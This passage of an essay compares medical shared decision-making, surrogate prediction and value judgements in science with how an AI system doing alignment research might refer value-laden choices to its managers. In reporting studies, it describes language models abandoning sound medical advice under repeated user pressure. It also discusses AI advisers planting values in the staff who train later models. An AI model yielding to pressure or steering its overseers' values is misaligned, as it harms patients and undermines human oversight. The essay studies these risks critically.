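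If Chang is right, the reason to prefer one option doesn't exist until somebody commits to it, so the critic of consultation was wrong to think that an accurate prediction could replace a committee's decision. Staff who hadn't made the choice themselves would have no more reason to defend recipe A than recipe B when the complaints arrived.

She therefore wants designers to build machines that detect hard choices and pass them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her team's work on such a system for recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, whose members decide which values matter most. Their answer settles the case and changes how the system ranks later candidates. The team is also building an app that takes people through the values at stake in a personal choice and helps them identify possible commitments. The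 project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can show at most that such a system is possible.

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), a student suggested to Chang that a machine that ignored hard choices would still get most decisions right. Chang compared such a machine to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and marry a particular girl. None of the parents' choices has to be bad, but a child who follows all of them becomes the person his parents wanted.

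In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) is more pessimistic about flagging. Wang argues that agents that optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify options that can't be ranked, and that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. However, an adviser might be able to find hard choices without inspecting its own rankings, by offering the manager a slightly better version of one recipe and seeing whether that settles the matter for her.

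### What an AI adviser would do

These views would have an AI system handle recipes A and B differently. As an informative adviser, it would tell the managers the measured effects of each recipe and wait for them to choose. As an interpretive adviser, it would ask questions to draw out their values. It might show them some of the harmful answers and wrongful refusals, ask which they would least like to explain to a user, and point out where their replies conflict with earlier decisions. As a deliberative adviser, it would argue about which values deserve weight. For example, it might argue that the managers should mind refusals more than they do, because someone whose question about a medicine goes unanswered at night may have nobody else to ask.

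Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, tested whether a language model could play all four of the Emanuels' doctors. They gave GPT-4 the breast cancer case and a description of each type of doctor, and asked it to write four conversations. The paternalistic doctor recommended removing the breast and told the patient that delay could let the cancer progress. The informative doctor described surgery, radiation, hormone therapy and chemotherapy. The interpretive doctor asked what mattered most to her, learned that she wanted to keep working and be there for her children, and arrived at a plan that avoided chemotherapy if possible. The deliberative doctor settled on removing only the tumour.

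Zohny and colleagues call this a proof of concept and note that it involved one case and no real patients. GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so her values came from the same source as the advice. In the excerpts they print, the deliberative doctor asks the patient which values "resonate" with her but never argues that one deserves more weight than another, although GPT-4 was prompted to do so. The study is fair evidence that a language model can change its manner on request, but much weaker evidence about whether one can help a real person form values.

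They hoped patients could use such systems to choose the kind of doctor they wanted, but also saw a risk. A patient who likes to decide alone might pick the informative style and keep a false belief that a more active doctor would have challenged. A patient who likes to defer might pick a style that encourages her to defer even more.

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes a larger role for language models. It builds on *scaffolded autonomy*, the idea that people can govern their own lives only with support from others, including help making their values precise. Under this proposal, the patient and doctor first discuss goals and values. The patient then talks to a language model at home for as long as she likes. She can ask questions she might be embarrassed to put to a busy surgeon, and the model helps her work out how her values bear on the treatments.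 The model then writes a report of her questions and any gaps in her understanding for the doctor, who reads it, talks through what is still unclear with her and confirms her consent.

An AI company could copy this arrangement by having one system develop the recipes, another help managers think about them, and a person read the record before anyone decides. Nobody has yet tested the medical version against ordinary consent.

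### Advisers who plant the values they help to form

The main objection to working out values together is that an adviser who helps people form their values can also instill values in them. The adviser could do this through argument, and Zohny and colleagues note that GPT-4 had already beaten human debaters at changing people's minds. Allen and colleagues concede that the order and wording of a model's questions could also suggest to a patient how to weigh, for example, a longer life against a more comfortable one, and could settle her doubts before she has thought them through.

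Raskoff explains why the danger is greatest where people most need help. A person facing a hard choice has no strong preference, so she is easy to steer, and whoever steers her takes away her chance to settle her values for herself. Defenders of nudges, small changes in how someone presents options, often say that nudges are harmless because anyone with a strong preference will resist them, but that defence does not apply to hard choices. Raskoff imagines a student torn between medicine and philosophy whose adviser enrols her in pre-medical courses and tells her she is free to cancel. She may drift into medicine and later come to prefer it, but her contentment would not show that the choice had been hers.

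Wilkinson and Levy reply that patients need protection from influence they don't want, not from all influence, because they couldn't make their values precise without other people. Allen and colleagues add that doctors are hardly neutral either. Small gifts from drug companies affect what they prescribe, and some earn more when they operate. This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI advisers with an imaginary doctor who influences nobody, but it doesn't show that AI advisers and real doctors influence patients equally strongly.

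Raskoff accepts that someone has to present the options in some way, but thinks an adviser can prompt a patient to reflect without pushing her towards either option. Allen and colleagues would have the model show several ways of weighing the competing values and ask patients for their own reasons. Zohny and colleagues suggest warning patients about the risk, encouraging them to discuss the advice with a human doctor, and perhaps having a second model check whether the first is manipulating patients rather than persuading them.

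Allen and colleagues also think a language model is easier to audit than a doctor. Auditors can check how it presents survival and mortality figures, or whether it asks more questions about one treatment than another. They seem right that the model's output is easier to audit, but their further claim that people can trace how it reached a recommendation is more doubtful.

Deciding what an audit should count as steering is harder. Good support should change some choices too, so, as Allen and colleagues recognise, comparing the choices of patients who used the model with those of patients who didn't isn't enough to identify steering. They propose checking whether patients' decisions match the values they had expressed before, stay stable on review and leave them with a sense of ownership, and whether patients remember the key facts and can explain their choice in terms of their own values.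 But someone with a skilfully planted value could pass nearly all of these tests. The comparison with earlier values is the most useful, but it is least informative when the person had no settled values beforehand.

A more direct test would randomly assign similar people to advisers that give the same facts but lean in opposite directions. If the two groups ended up with opposite values, those values would have come from the advisers. An AI company would have good reason to run this test before letting a system argue with its staff about how to train the next model. Staff could train a value they picked up from the system into the next model, which might then advise them on how to train its successor.

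## The case that value judgements run through technical work

Wennberg's categories work only if some decisions depend on what people value and others don't. Several philosophers and doctors argue that no decision is free of values, because even routine technical work involves judgements about which outcomes matter and which mistakes are tolerable. If they are right, an AI system told to refer value questions to humans and handle technical ones itself couldn't follow that instruction, because every technical question would also involve values.

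### Value judgements in routine medicine

In 1973 the medical ethicist Robert Veatch accused doctors of generalising their expertise. He meant that doctors know more than their patients about what a treatment does, and wrongly infer that they are also better judges of whether it is worth having. This is a reason to leave preference-sensitive choices to patients, so it is consistent with Wennberg's categories. But Veatch later made the stronger claim that every clinical decision involves a value judgement, which seems to leave nothing for doctors to settle from the evidence alone.

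In *The Puzzling Case of the Broken Arm*, Veatch discusses a decision that hardly anyone would think of as an ethical question. A student broke his wrist playing frisbee, broke it again at a roller rink, and had one operation to put pins in the bone and another to take them out. His surgeon then put the arm in a cast and said that most surgeons would leave it on for about seven weeks, but that he could remove it in about four if the student was careful.

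Veatch points out that the surgeon may differ from his colleagues only in how much he would hate wearing a cast and how little he would mind being careful. Their disagreement sounds technical, but they may agree on every relevant fact. Someone who shares the surgeon's feelings should have the cast off early, while someone who leads an active life and would worry about the unprotected arm should keep it on longer. Veatch concludes that no number of weeks is correct for everyone, and that the student's feelings should decide the matter because it is his arm.

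Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, quotes a more general argument from Veatch. Even a doctor who thinks only about health has to weigh a longer life against less suffering, or better health against a risk of pain, and Veatch says that medical expertise doesn't make anyone an expert in those trade-offs.

The argument also applies to effective care, because Wennberg defines it as treatment of proven benefit, and deciding what counts as a benefit involves values. *Objective Standards of Medical Judgment*, an article about abortion law in Texas, argues that doctors draw on their own values when they judge what benefits or harms a patient. A beta blocker after a heart attack counts as beneficial because nearly all heart attack patients want to live longer, so calling it beneficial is a value judgement, though one that very few patients would dispute.

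Some supporters of shared decision-making have drawn the same conclusion. Zackary Berger, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, heard speakers at a healthcare communication conference say several times that there is "no such thing" as a preference-sensitive decision, because all decisions are sensitive to preferences. On this view, taking a pill or phoning someone about a symptom depends on preferences as much as choosing an operation does.

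### Values built into medical software

Designers of medical software can settle a value question before the patient arrives. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. In 2019 the ethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that it ranked treatments likely to maximise a patient's lifespan above those most likely to protect her quality of life. A patient who would give up some months of life to feel well in the time she has left would find her best option low on the list. The program's designers had made that trade-off for her, and she might never learn of it.

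*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) discusses McDougall's argument and two similar cases. The first is a program that recommends insulin doses to keep blood sugar under control. Tight control carries a risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which some patients would rather avoid. The second is any program that diagnoses disease from a probability. Its makers have to choose how high the probability must be before the program reports the disease. A high cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and patients differ over which they fear more.

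Hatherley doubts that any of this threatens patients' autonomy, because the doctor still discusses the options with the patient and can correct for the program's priorities if she knows what they are. Medical textbooks also contain values, and doctors' own cut-offs differ. These are reasonable replies to the view that doctors should disclose every use of such software, which is Hatherley's subject. But they don't support the idea that technical work can be free of values. If textbooks contain value judgements too, then medicine contains more of them than the ones McDougall objected to.

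The first reply also depends on having a doctor who knows the program's priorities. Suppose an AI system tries two hundred training methods and shows its managers the best three. The ranking depends on how much weight the system gave each kind of harm, and the managers can't correct for those weights unless they know how the ranking works. Even if they choose freely among the three, the method they would have liked most may not be one of them.

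### How much evidence is enough

In medicine the argument is mostly about outcomes that patients care about. Philosophers of science have a second argument, which applies even to a researcher who cares only about the truth. It concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, where the two errors differ in cost. Richard Rudner gave the classic version in 1953:

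1. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one may be wrong.
2. She therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so she can't accept or reject hypotheses without making value judgements.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Anyone sensible would demand much more evidence for the first.

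The treatment formula can be adapted to this. If releasing an unsafe training recipe costs U and holding back a safe one costs H, a new recipe is worth releasing when p, the probability that it is safe, meets the condition

p > U / (U + H)

If releasing an unsafe recipe is as bad as holding back a safe one, a probability above 0.5 that the recipe is safe is enough to accept it as safe. If releasing an unsafe one is 19 times as bad, the probability must be above 0.95. Two researchers who both put the probability at 0.9 could therefore disagree about whether to accept the recipe as safe, and further discussion of the data would not resolve the disagreement.

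The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values enter research before the results are reported. If she is right, a researcher can't avoid value judgements by reporting that p is 0.9 and leaving U and H to somebody else. As Leonard Dung summarises her point in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, scientists make one kind of error more likely and the other less likely when they choose a method, classify their data or interpret a result. At each of these stages, as well as at the end, they should therefore consider which error would do more harm.

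Douglas's best-known example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who doesn't, and that choice becomes part of the data before anyone calculates a probability.

The size of a test raises the same problem. Suppose an AI system tries a recipe on 1,000 queries and finds no harmful answers. If the recipe produces 10 harmful answers per 10,000 queries, it will pass this test about 37% of the time. It would pass a test of 5,000 queries less than 1% of the time, but that test costs five times as much. A system that chooses the smaller test has accepted a fairly high chance of missing the problem to save money. Choosing a sample size looks like a technical job, so the system would probably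 not think to ask anyone about it.

### What "aligned" and "harmful" mean

Dung, whose manuscript has not yet been peer-reviewed, argues that values influence some sciences more than others, and alignment research a great deal. He calls a field *strongly value-laden* if its researchers run a high risk of error, their errors matter directly to society, and its central claims contain value judgements.

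The first two conditions are fairly easy to establish. Alignment research is young, and researchers disagree about its methods, concepts and basic assumptions. Companies use its results to decide which systems to release, and regulators may come to rely on them too. Dung thinks it is often worse to believe that a system is aligned when it isn't than to make the opposite mistake. He notes that some alignment researchers reason this way. When Burns and colleagues tested in 2023 whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, they wrote that the stakes called for "extremely high reliability" in advance.

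Dung borrows an idea for the third condition from Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who studies the science of wellbeing. A *mixed claim* is a causal or statistical claim in which at least one term presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce wellbeing" is an example. Researchers can test it with a survey, but only after deciding what wellbeing is, and those who define it as pleasure may get a different answer from those who define it as achievement. "This training method makes chatbots less harmful" has the same structure.

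Dung's main example is a 2022 paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues on training a chatbot by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rank a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those ranked highly. Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers who compared the answers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, rather than defining the words themselves. They acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help in deciding how a chatbot should behave, but considered the crowdworkers' judgements good enough for a study of "technical alignment".

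Dung gives a good example of how a value judgement can change a scientific finding, not just the label we give it. Suppose that long, careful answers are often more helpful than users think, because they take effort to read but are worth it. A chatbot trained on users' ratings is then less helpful than its scores suggest, and the training method works less well than researchers had believed. This different judgement about what counts as "helpful" has changed a general conclusion about how hard models are to align.

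The same thing can happen to the training recipes. Recipe C looked like a case of effective care, but someone had to decide which answers were harmful. Suppose 60 of the questions that A refuses are about doses of recreational drugs, and C answers all 60. Whoever wrote the test considered such answers harmless, but a second team considers them harmful. When the second team marks the same test, C's harmful answers rise from 4 to 64. A still has 4 harmful answers, and its wrongful refusals fall from 300 to 240 because the team thinks A was right to refuse those 60 questions.

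| Who decides what is harmful | Recipe | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | A | 4 | 300 |
| First team | C | 4 | 110 |
| Second team | A | 4 | 240 |
| Second team | C | 64 | 110 |

C is the better recipe under the first team's definition, whatever anyone's priorities, so the AI system can adopt it without asking. Under the second team's definition, C produces 60 more harmful answers and 130 fewer wrongful refusals than A, so anyone who thinks a harmful answer is worse than about two wrongful refusals should prefer A. Only the definition has changed, not how either recipe behaves. An AI system that used the first team's definition would find nothing to refer to humans, even though the choice of definition had determined that C was better.

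### Stating the values as an assumption

The best reply to this case comes from the philosopher Gregor Betz, who defends the ideal of science without value judgements. According to Dung, Betz proposes that scientists put uncertain assumptions, including values, into the "if" part of a conditional sentence. A researcher would say that if "harmful" means what the first team took it to mean, recipe C produces 4 harmful answers per 10,000 queries and recipe B produces 10, rather than saying outright that C is less harmful than B. People who reject the first team's definition can accept the conditional sentence, because it doesn't commit them to that definition.

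In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues worked out thresholds for the blood-clot drug, each for a patient with a stated preference. An AI researcher can deal with inductive risk in a similar way, by reporting that 1,000 queries produced no harmful answers and that a recipe that gives 10 harmful answers per 10,000 queries would pass such a test 37% of the time.

Dung mostly replies that alignment researchers don't do this. None of the abstracts of the experimental studies he cites describes an assumption as ethical or says that the conclusions depend on ethical assumptions. He accepts that researchers usually say how they measured harmlessness, but he thinks they should also identify the assumption as ethical, make clear when stating their main results that the results depend on it, and mention that reasonable people might assume something else.

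His evidence is a handful of well-known papers, and he says it would take a full review to show how common the problem is. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) come close to such a review in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91% didn't refer to any particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

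These figures support Dung, though not conclusively. Smart and colleagues started from four famous papers on training models with feedback or to be helpful and harmless, then collected others that cited them, so other kinds of work are probably under-represented. Two people reading the same paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined values. A paper could also define its values carefully but still present its results as though they held for everyone. Research since 2024 may be better, and there are exceptions even among the older papers. One that Smart and colleagues quote says plainly that its method aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

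Betz's advice could be sound even if researchers rarely follow it. Dung more or less concedes this, since he recommends stating results conditionally when an assumption is both important and hard to settle. He objects in principle that nobody could do this for every assumption. If values affect each stage of a study, a complete report would contain too many conditionals to be usable. Researchers would still have to decide which alternative assumptions were worth mentioning, and that requires a value judgement.

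This objection seems right about people, but it may apply less to AI systems. A human team that has spent months on a study is unlikely to repeat the analysis under five definitions of harm. An AI system could rescore its stored results under all five with fairly little effort, and keep the report short by mentioning only the definitions that change the conclusion. Somebody would still have to supply the five definitions.

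### Differences of degree

In a milder reply to the speakers at his conference, Berger accepts that every decision involves values but says decisions can still be sorted. His list of decisions includes giving CPR to a stranger in the street and forgoing resuscitation if one's own heart stops. He thinks preferences are prominent in some decisions and not in others, and that people who ignore the difference may fail to notice when preferences matter most.

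Groll gives a better account of the difference. He imagines a forty-year-old diabetic man with gangrene in his little toe, who may die unless a surgeon removes the toe. In one version, the man refuses because he believes the toe will heal without treatment. He and his doctor both want him free of gangrene, and medical evidence can show that he is wrong about how to achieve that. In another, he refuses because he would rather die with ten toes than live with nine, and no study could show that he is mistaken about that.

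Groll doesn't dispute Veatch's claim that both decisions involve values. He argues that nobody disagrees about the values in the first version, so the decision still needs the doctor's expertise. But in Veatch's cast example, patients do differ over how much they would mind wearing a cast for three more weeks. An AI system can therefore still ask, as it did for recipes A and B, whether reasonable people's values would lead them to different choices.

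Dung's argument allows for this, since it starts from the claim that values matter more in some sciences than in others. He accepts that values may hardly affect some alignment research, such as basic work on the inner workings of very simple models, where little is at stake and researchers understand the system well.

Groll also warns that people can seem to agree on a goal when they agree only on a word. He describes a woman who feels that she is a legless person in a body with legs, and asks her doctor to amputate one. Both say they want her to be as healthy as possible. They disagree about what health is, although they appear to disagree only about how to achieve it. Two managers who both ask for a harmless chatbot could likewise disagree about what "harmless" means, and an AI system that assumed they shared a goal would treat a dispute about values as a technical problem.

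The system could guard against this by showing the managers a sample of borderline answers before the research starts and asking each of them separately which ones are harmful. If they agree, it can treat much of the later work as a search for the best means to a shared end. If they disagree, they need to settle the definition early, because it will affect every later comparison. The same goes for the tolerable error rate, which determines how large the tests should be.

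Dung wouldn't leave such questions to a company's managers alone. He suggests that panels of ordinary citizens could hear from experts and then examine which value assumptions are appropriate. He also wants more public funding so that people without a commercial interest do more of the research. He thinks public and expert opinion should inform researchers' work and modestly constrain it, but that researchers don't have to obey the public on every point.

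None of this gives an AI system a list of value-free decisions it can safely make on its own. The system can only test a decision by repeating the comparison under different definitions and different assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, and refer the decision if the answer changes. Deciding which definitions and assumptions are reasonable enough to try is also a value judgement. If the system decides this itself and leaves out the second team's definition, recipe C will pass the test.

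## The case for letting the expert settle preferences as well

Patients often choose a treatment because they are mistaken about what it does. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites an American study of people with stable heart disease who were having a narrowed artery opened. Nearly 90% of them believed that this would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence to the contrary. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A doctor who does what such patients ask may give them something they would refuse if they knew more. She might do better to work out what they would want if well informed, and if she could do that reliably,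 it isn't obvious why she would need to ask them.

### Preference diagnosis

Mulley and colleagues use *preference diagnosis* to mean an inference about what a patient would choose if fully informed, and *preference misdiagnosis* to mean an expert's wrong belief about that choice. In their example, Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure, learns that she has breast cancer. She dreads surgery but accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. Afterwards she talks to a friend with breast cancer who chose hormone therapy because she expected to die of something else first. Susan realises that she would have done the same.

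A second woman, Linda, never had cancer but has surgery because the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. Neither woman needed her operation. Linda's hospital starts an inquiry at once, but nobody investigates Susan's case, because only Susan knows that anything went wrong. Doctors seldom find out about their preference misdiagnoses, so they have little chance to learn from them.

Mulley and colleagues recommend three steps:

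1. The doctor sets aside her own tastes. Asking herself what she would advise her husband to do can mislead her, because the patient may mind different things. She should also be wary of favouring the treatment she specialises in.
2. She makes a provisional diagnosis from data, perhaps before she meets the patient. Useful data include the priorities of people who have the illness, the treatments that especially well-informed patients choose (such as doctors who fall ill), and any general attitudes in the patient's own records.
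3. She talks to the patient. She explains that there is a choice, goes through the options while watching how he reacts, and asks whether he is ready to decide or would like a recommendation. If he wants one, she checks that she has understood what matters most to him, and then asks whether her recommendation feels right.

An adviser could carry out the first two steps without the patient. Similarly, an AI system could study every trade-off its managers had approved and arrive at a provisional diagnosis before any meeting. But Mulley and colleagues insist on the third step whenever possible, because no patient is certain to be average. They also admit that the data for the second step were "sparse to non-existent". And if a well-informed patient makes a choice that fits his stated priorities, they think the doctor has nothing left to diagnose. Their method improves the advice patients get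 without replacing the patient's decision.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

The third step is impossible if the patient is in a coma. Most American states then direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses a review of 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Patients said what they would want in imagined situations, such as whether doctors should restart their heart after months in a coma, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, about 68% of the predictions were correct.

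Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' preferences no better than next of kin did, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't help. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates. In real decisions, some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences.

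Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest. The rule takes no account of who the patient is, so in these scenarios decades of knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage.

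These percentages can still make prediction look easier than it is. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered imagined strokes, and surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for every patient would have been more accurate. Across four scenarios, kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

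An AI system that predicts its managers' decisions could look accurate for the same reason. If they approve 97 of every 100 proposals, a system that always predicts approval will be right 97% of the time, but it will miss every proposal they would reject, and those are the ones it most needs to refer to them.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*. They wanted to survey a large sample of the public about the treatments they would want in various situations, and to record facts such as their age, gender and religion. An algorithm would then use the correlations between these facts and people's preferences to predict what a particular unconscious patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such predictor built with machine learning, using data from 1,811 Swiss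 survey participants. The predictor was at most 70.6% accurate, about the same as a typical surrogate.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose fine-tuning a language model on text by or about the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. They discuss a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on surveys might indicate that most young women would not, while one trained on her own writing might indicate that she probably would. Ideally, the personalized predictor would also estimate how sure she would be and how much she would want her family involved.

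In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that nobody had yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of this design. They accept that nobody can check its predictions directly, because the patient can't confirm them, and if she recovers she may no longer want what she wanted before. The best available test is to ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in imagined situations, and compare their answers with the predictions. Language models also tend to sound confident even when their evidence is weak, so the 2024 article recommends that the predictor estimate and report its own uncertainty.

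Developers have to decide what a predictor should predict. On BMJ's blog site, the developers of a predictor for resuscitation list several candidates, including the instruction in the patient's record, the one the patient would have wanted, and the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussion. An AI system could likewise predict what its managers would say today, after reading all the evidence, or after a week of argument. Records of past decisions are direct evidence only of what managers said with the information and time they had. For the other two targets, somebody has to decide how much information and argument is enough, which is partly a value judgement.

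### When an imperfect delegate is good enough

An adviser can be worth relying on without predicting people's preferences perfectly. People hand their investments to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when such delegation is rational. In its model, this depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the delegator's, and its *reach* (the range of problems it can take on). The model assumes that both parties maximise expected value, which real people and AI systems often fail to do.

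They prove that a person can rationally let an agent make every possible decision only if its values match hers almost perfectly. She would have to agree with it about any two options once she knew what it believed and wanted. In the training recipe example, suppose the managers think one harmful answer is as bad as 50 wrongful refusals, and the AI system thinks it is as bad as 40. The threshold weight between recipes A and B was 30, so both would choose A and the system's mistake would do no harm. But managers who hand over every such choice will sooner or later hand over one with a threshold of 45, and the system will choose the wrong recipe.

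Limited delegation requires much less. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold a loss of 5, a gain of 3 or a gain of 8. The average is 2, so on her own she always opens it. Bob can rule out one of the values that isn't in the box before deciding. But he is equally likely to value the contents at 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. If he decides for her, she gets about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

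Now suppose Bob's valuation differs from Alice's by only 0.5 in either direction. He would open the box unless he had ruled out the 8, and she would get 2.33 on average. She should let him decide, because the difference in their values is too small to change any of his choices.

Delegation can also be worthwhile when the other agent has more options. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose from three boxes, while Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he charged a small fee. An AI system that can try hundreds of training methods has a similar advantage over a human team. As Herrmann and colleagues point out, having more options can also do harm if some of them are much worse.

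This is the best argument for letting an adviser settle some preferences without asking. However, people who delegate still need some idea of how much the adviser's values differ from their own, and in which decisions the difference would matter. Researchers have begun to measure this for language models that give medical advice.

### How language models respond to patients' values

In March 2026 the physician Sanjay Basu published *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, which tested four models on one cancer case and one heart case. He gave each model each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a different statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). They always reported noting the patient's values, but their ratings changed by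 an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. Basu also gives this as 3% to 7%, which contradicts his other figures. When a statement should have shifted the rating in a particular direction, it did so between 62.5% and 100% of the time.

When one of the models was told to list the patient's values before it reasoned, its recommendations changed slightly less. A model's statement that it has considered someone's values is therefore poor evidence that those values affected its advice. It is harder to say that the recommendations changed too little, because Basu had no independent standard for how much they should have changed. A patient with chest pain who dislikes side effects may need much the same tests as one who doesn't mind them. Basu also ran each combination only once, and nobody compared the models' ratings with a doctor's.

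*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and 25 American doctors on 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will or discharge him. In 24 of the cases, neither option won more than 70% of the doctors' votes. Each model answered each case ten times. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors.

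A single doctor would probably also give the same answer if asked ten times, so a model's consistency isn't a fault in itself. It becomes a concern because a hospital might use one model for all its patients. Doctors differ in their priorities, and patients who disagree with one can look for another, but a widely used model would apply the same priorities to everyone.

Chandak and colleagues also estimated those priorities by labelling which values each option served and fitting weights to the choices. Respect for the patient's wishes got 43.7% of the weight in the doctors' choices, but 6.1% to 12.8% in those of four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The other eight models were within the range of individual doctors. The exact weights are uncertain, because the estimated order of a model's priorities often changed when other doctors relabelled the cases. The ranking of models by their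 distance from the doctors was more stable. A model that matched the doctors perfectly could still misjudge patients, because doctors misjudge them too.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) seems to show the opposite problem. The researchers wrote 450 cases about older people, children and animals, each with a recommended action and a clinically inferior one. Another language model played the caregiver, who either asked neutral questions or kept requesting the inferior action for up to five turns. The researchers counted how often models that first gave appropriate advice switched to inappropriate care. Requests for the inferior action raised the switching rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5's rate reached 70.2% by the fifth turn, compared with 19.3% after neutral questions.

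In 112 of the cases about older people, the researchers compared the same requests made by the patient and by the patient's adult child. The increase was 35.4 points for patients and 33.4 for their children, a difference that could be due to chance. When a caregiver asked for the inferior action, only 12.6% of the models' first inappropriate answers and 17.5% of the final answers that were still appropriate included a question about what the patient wanted or a recommendation to ask.

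Another language model rated whether the care was appropriate, and its ratings may overstate the effect. On a smaller set of conversations that two medical trainees also reviewed, the model's ratings showed an increase of 46.7 points, while the trainees' ratings showed smaller but still substantial increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points.

The findings of too little and too much sensitivity are compatible because the studies measure different things. Basu's patients stated general values, which should often change the recommendation when more than one treatment is acceptable. Mishra and colleagues' users asked for a particular action that the evidence counted against, and their request shouldn't have changed the recommendation. The same model could do badly on both tests by giving too little weight to what patients care about and too much to what users ask for.

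Repetition probably also explains part of the contrast. Basu's patients spoke once, while the users in Mishra and colleagues' study kept requesting the inferior action. All but one of the models switched in their first answer in only 2.3% to 8.1% of cases, and most of the switching came later. The two studies also used different models and cases. A better test would give the same models both kinds of case. Users would state a value in some conversations and demand a treatment in others, both once and repeatedly. A good adviser would change its recommendation if the user stated a new value that justified the change, but not because the user repeated a request.

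An AI system doing alignment research would need the same ability. If managers told it that wrongful refusals worried them, it should reconsider recipes A and B. If they kept asking it to leave a leaked test question in the training data, it should keep explaining why that would spoil the results. None of these studies tested AI research, but they give little reason to trust current models to infer their managers' values without asking.

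### Authority as well as accuracy

Another objection is that even a perfect prediction of what a patient would choose doesn't give the expert the authority to choose for her. Suppose a surgeon correctly predicts that a woman with early breast cancer would choose to keep her breast, and he performs breast-conserving surgery without asking her. She gets the treatment she would have chosen, but most people would say he wronged her by not letting her make the choice.

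*Paediatric Preference Prediction* helps explain the difference by dividing a surrogate's task into two parts: the factual question of what the patient would have decided, and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to make that decision. A better predictor helps only with the factual question. According to the article, the key principle for adults who can decide for themselves is to respect their autonomy and be guided by their wishes.

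The objection is much weaker for patients who can't choose. Somebody else has to decide for them anyway, so a predictor doesn't take a decision away from them. Some critics still object to basing the prediction on facts such as age or religion, which the patient might not regard as reasons for her choice. Earp and colleagues think training the predictor on her own writing would largely meet this objection. Other critics object that a machine can't appreciate the reasons and values behind her preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds human surrogates to this standard. A husband who accurately reports what his wife once told him she wanted respects her wishes even if he never understood why she wanted it.

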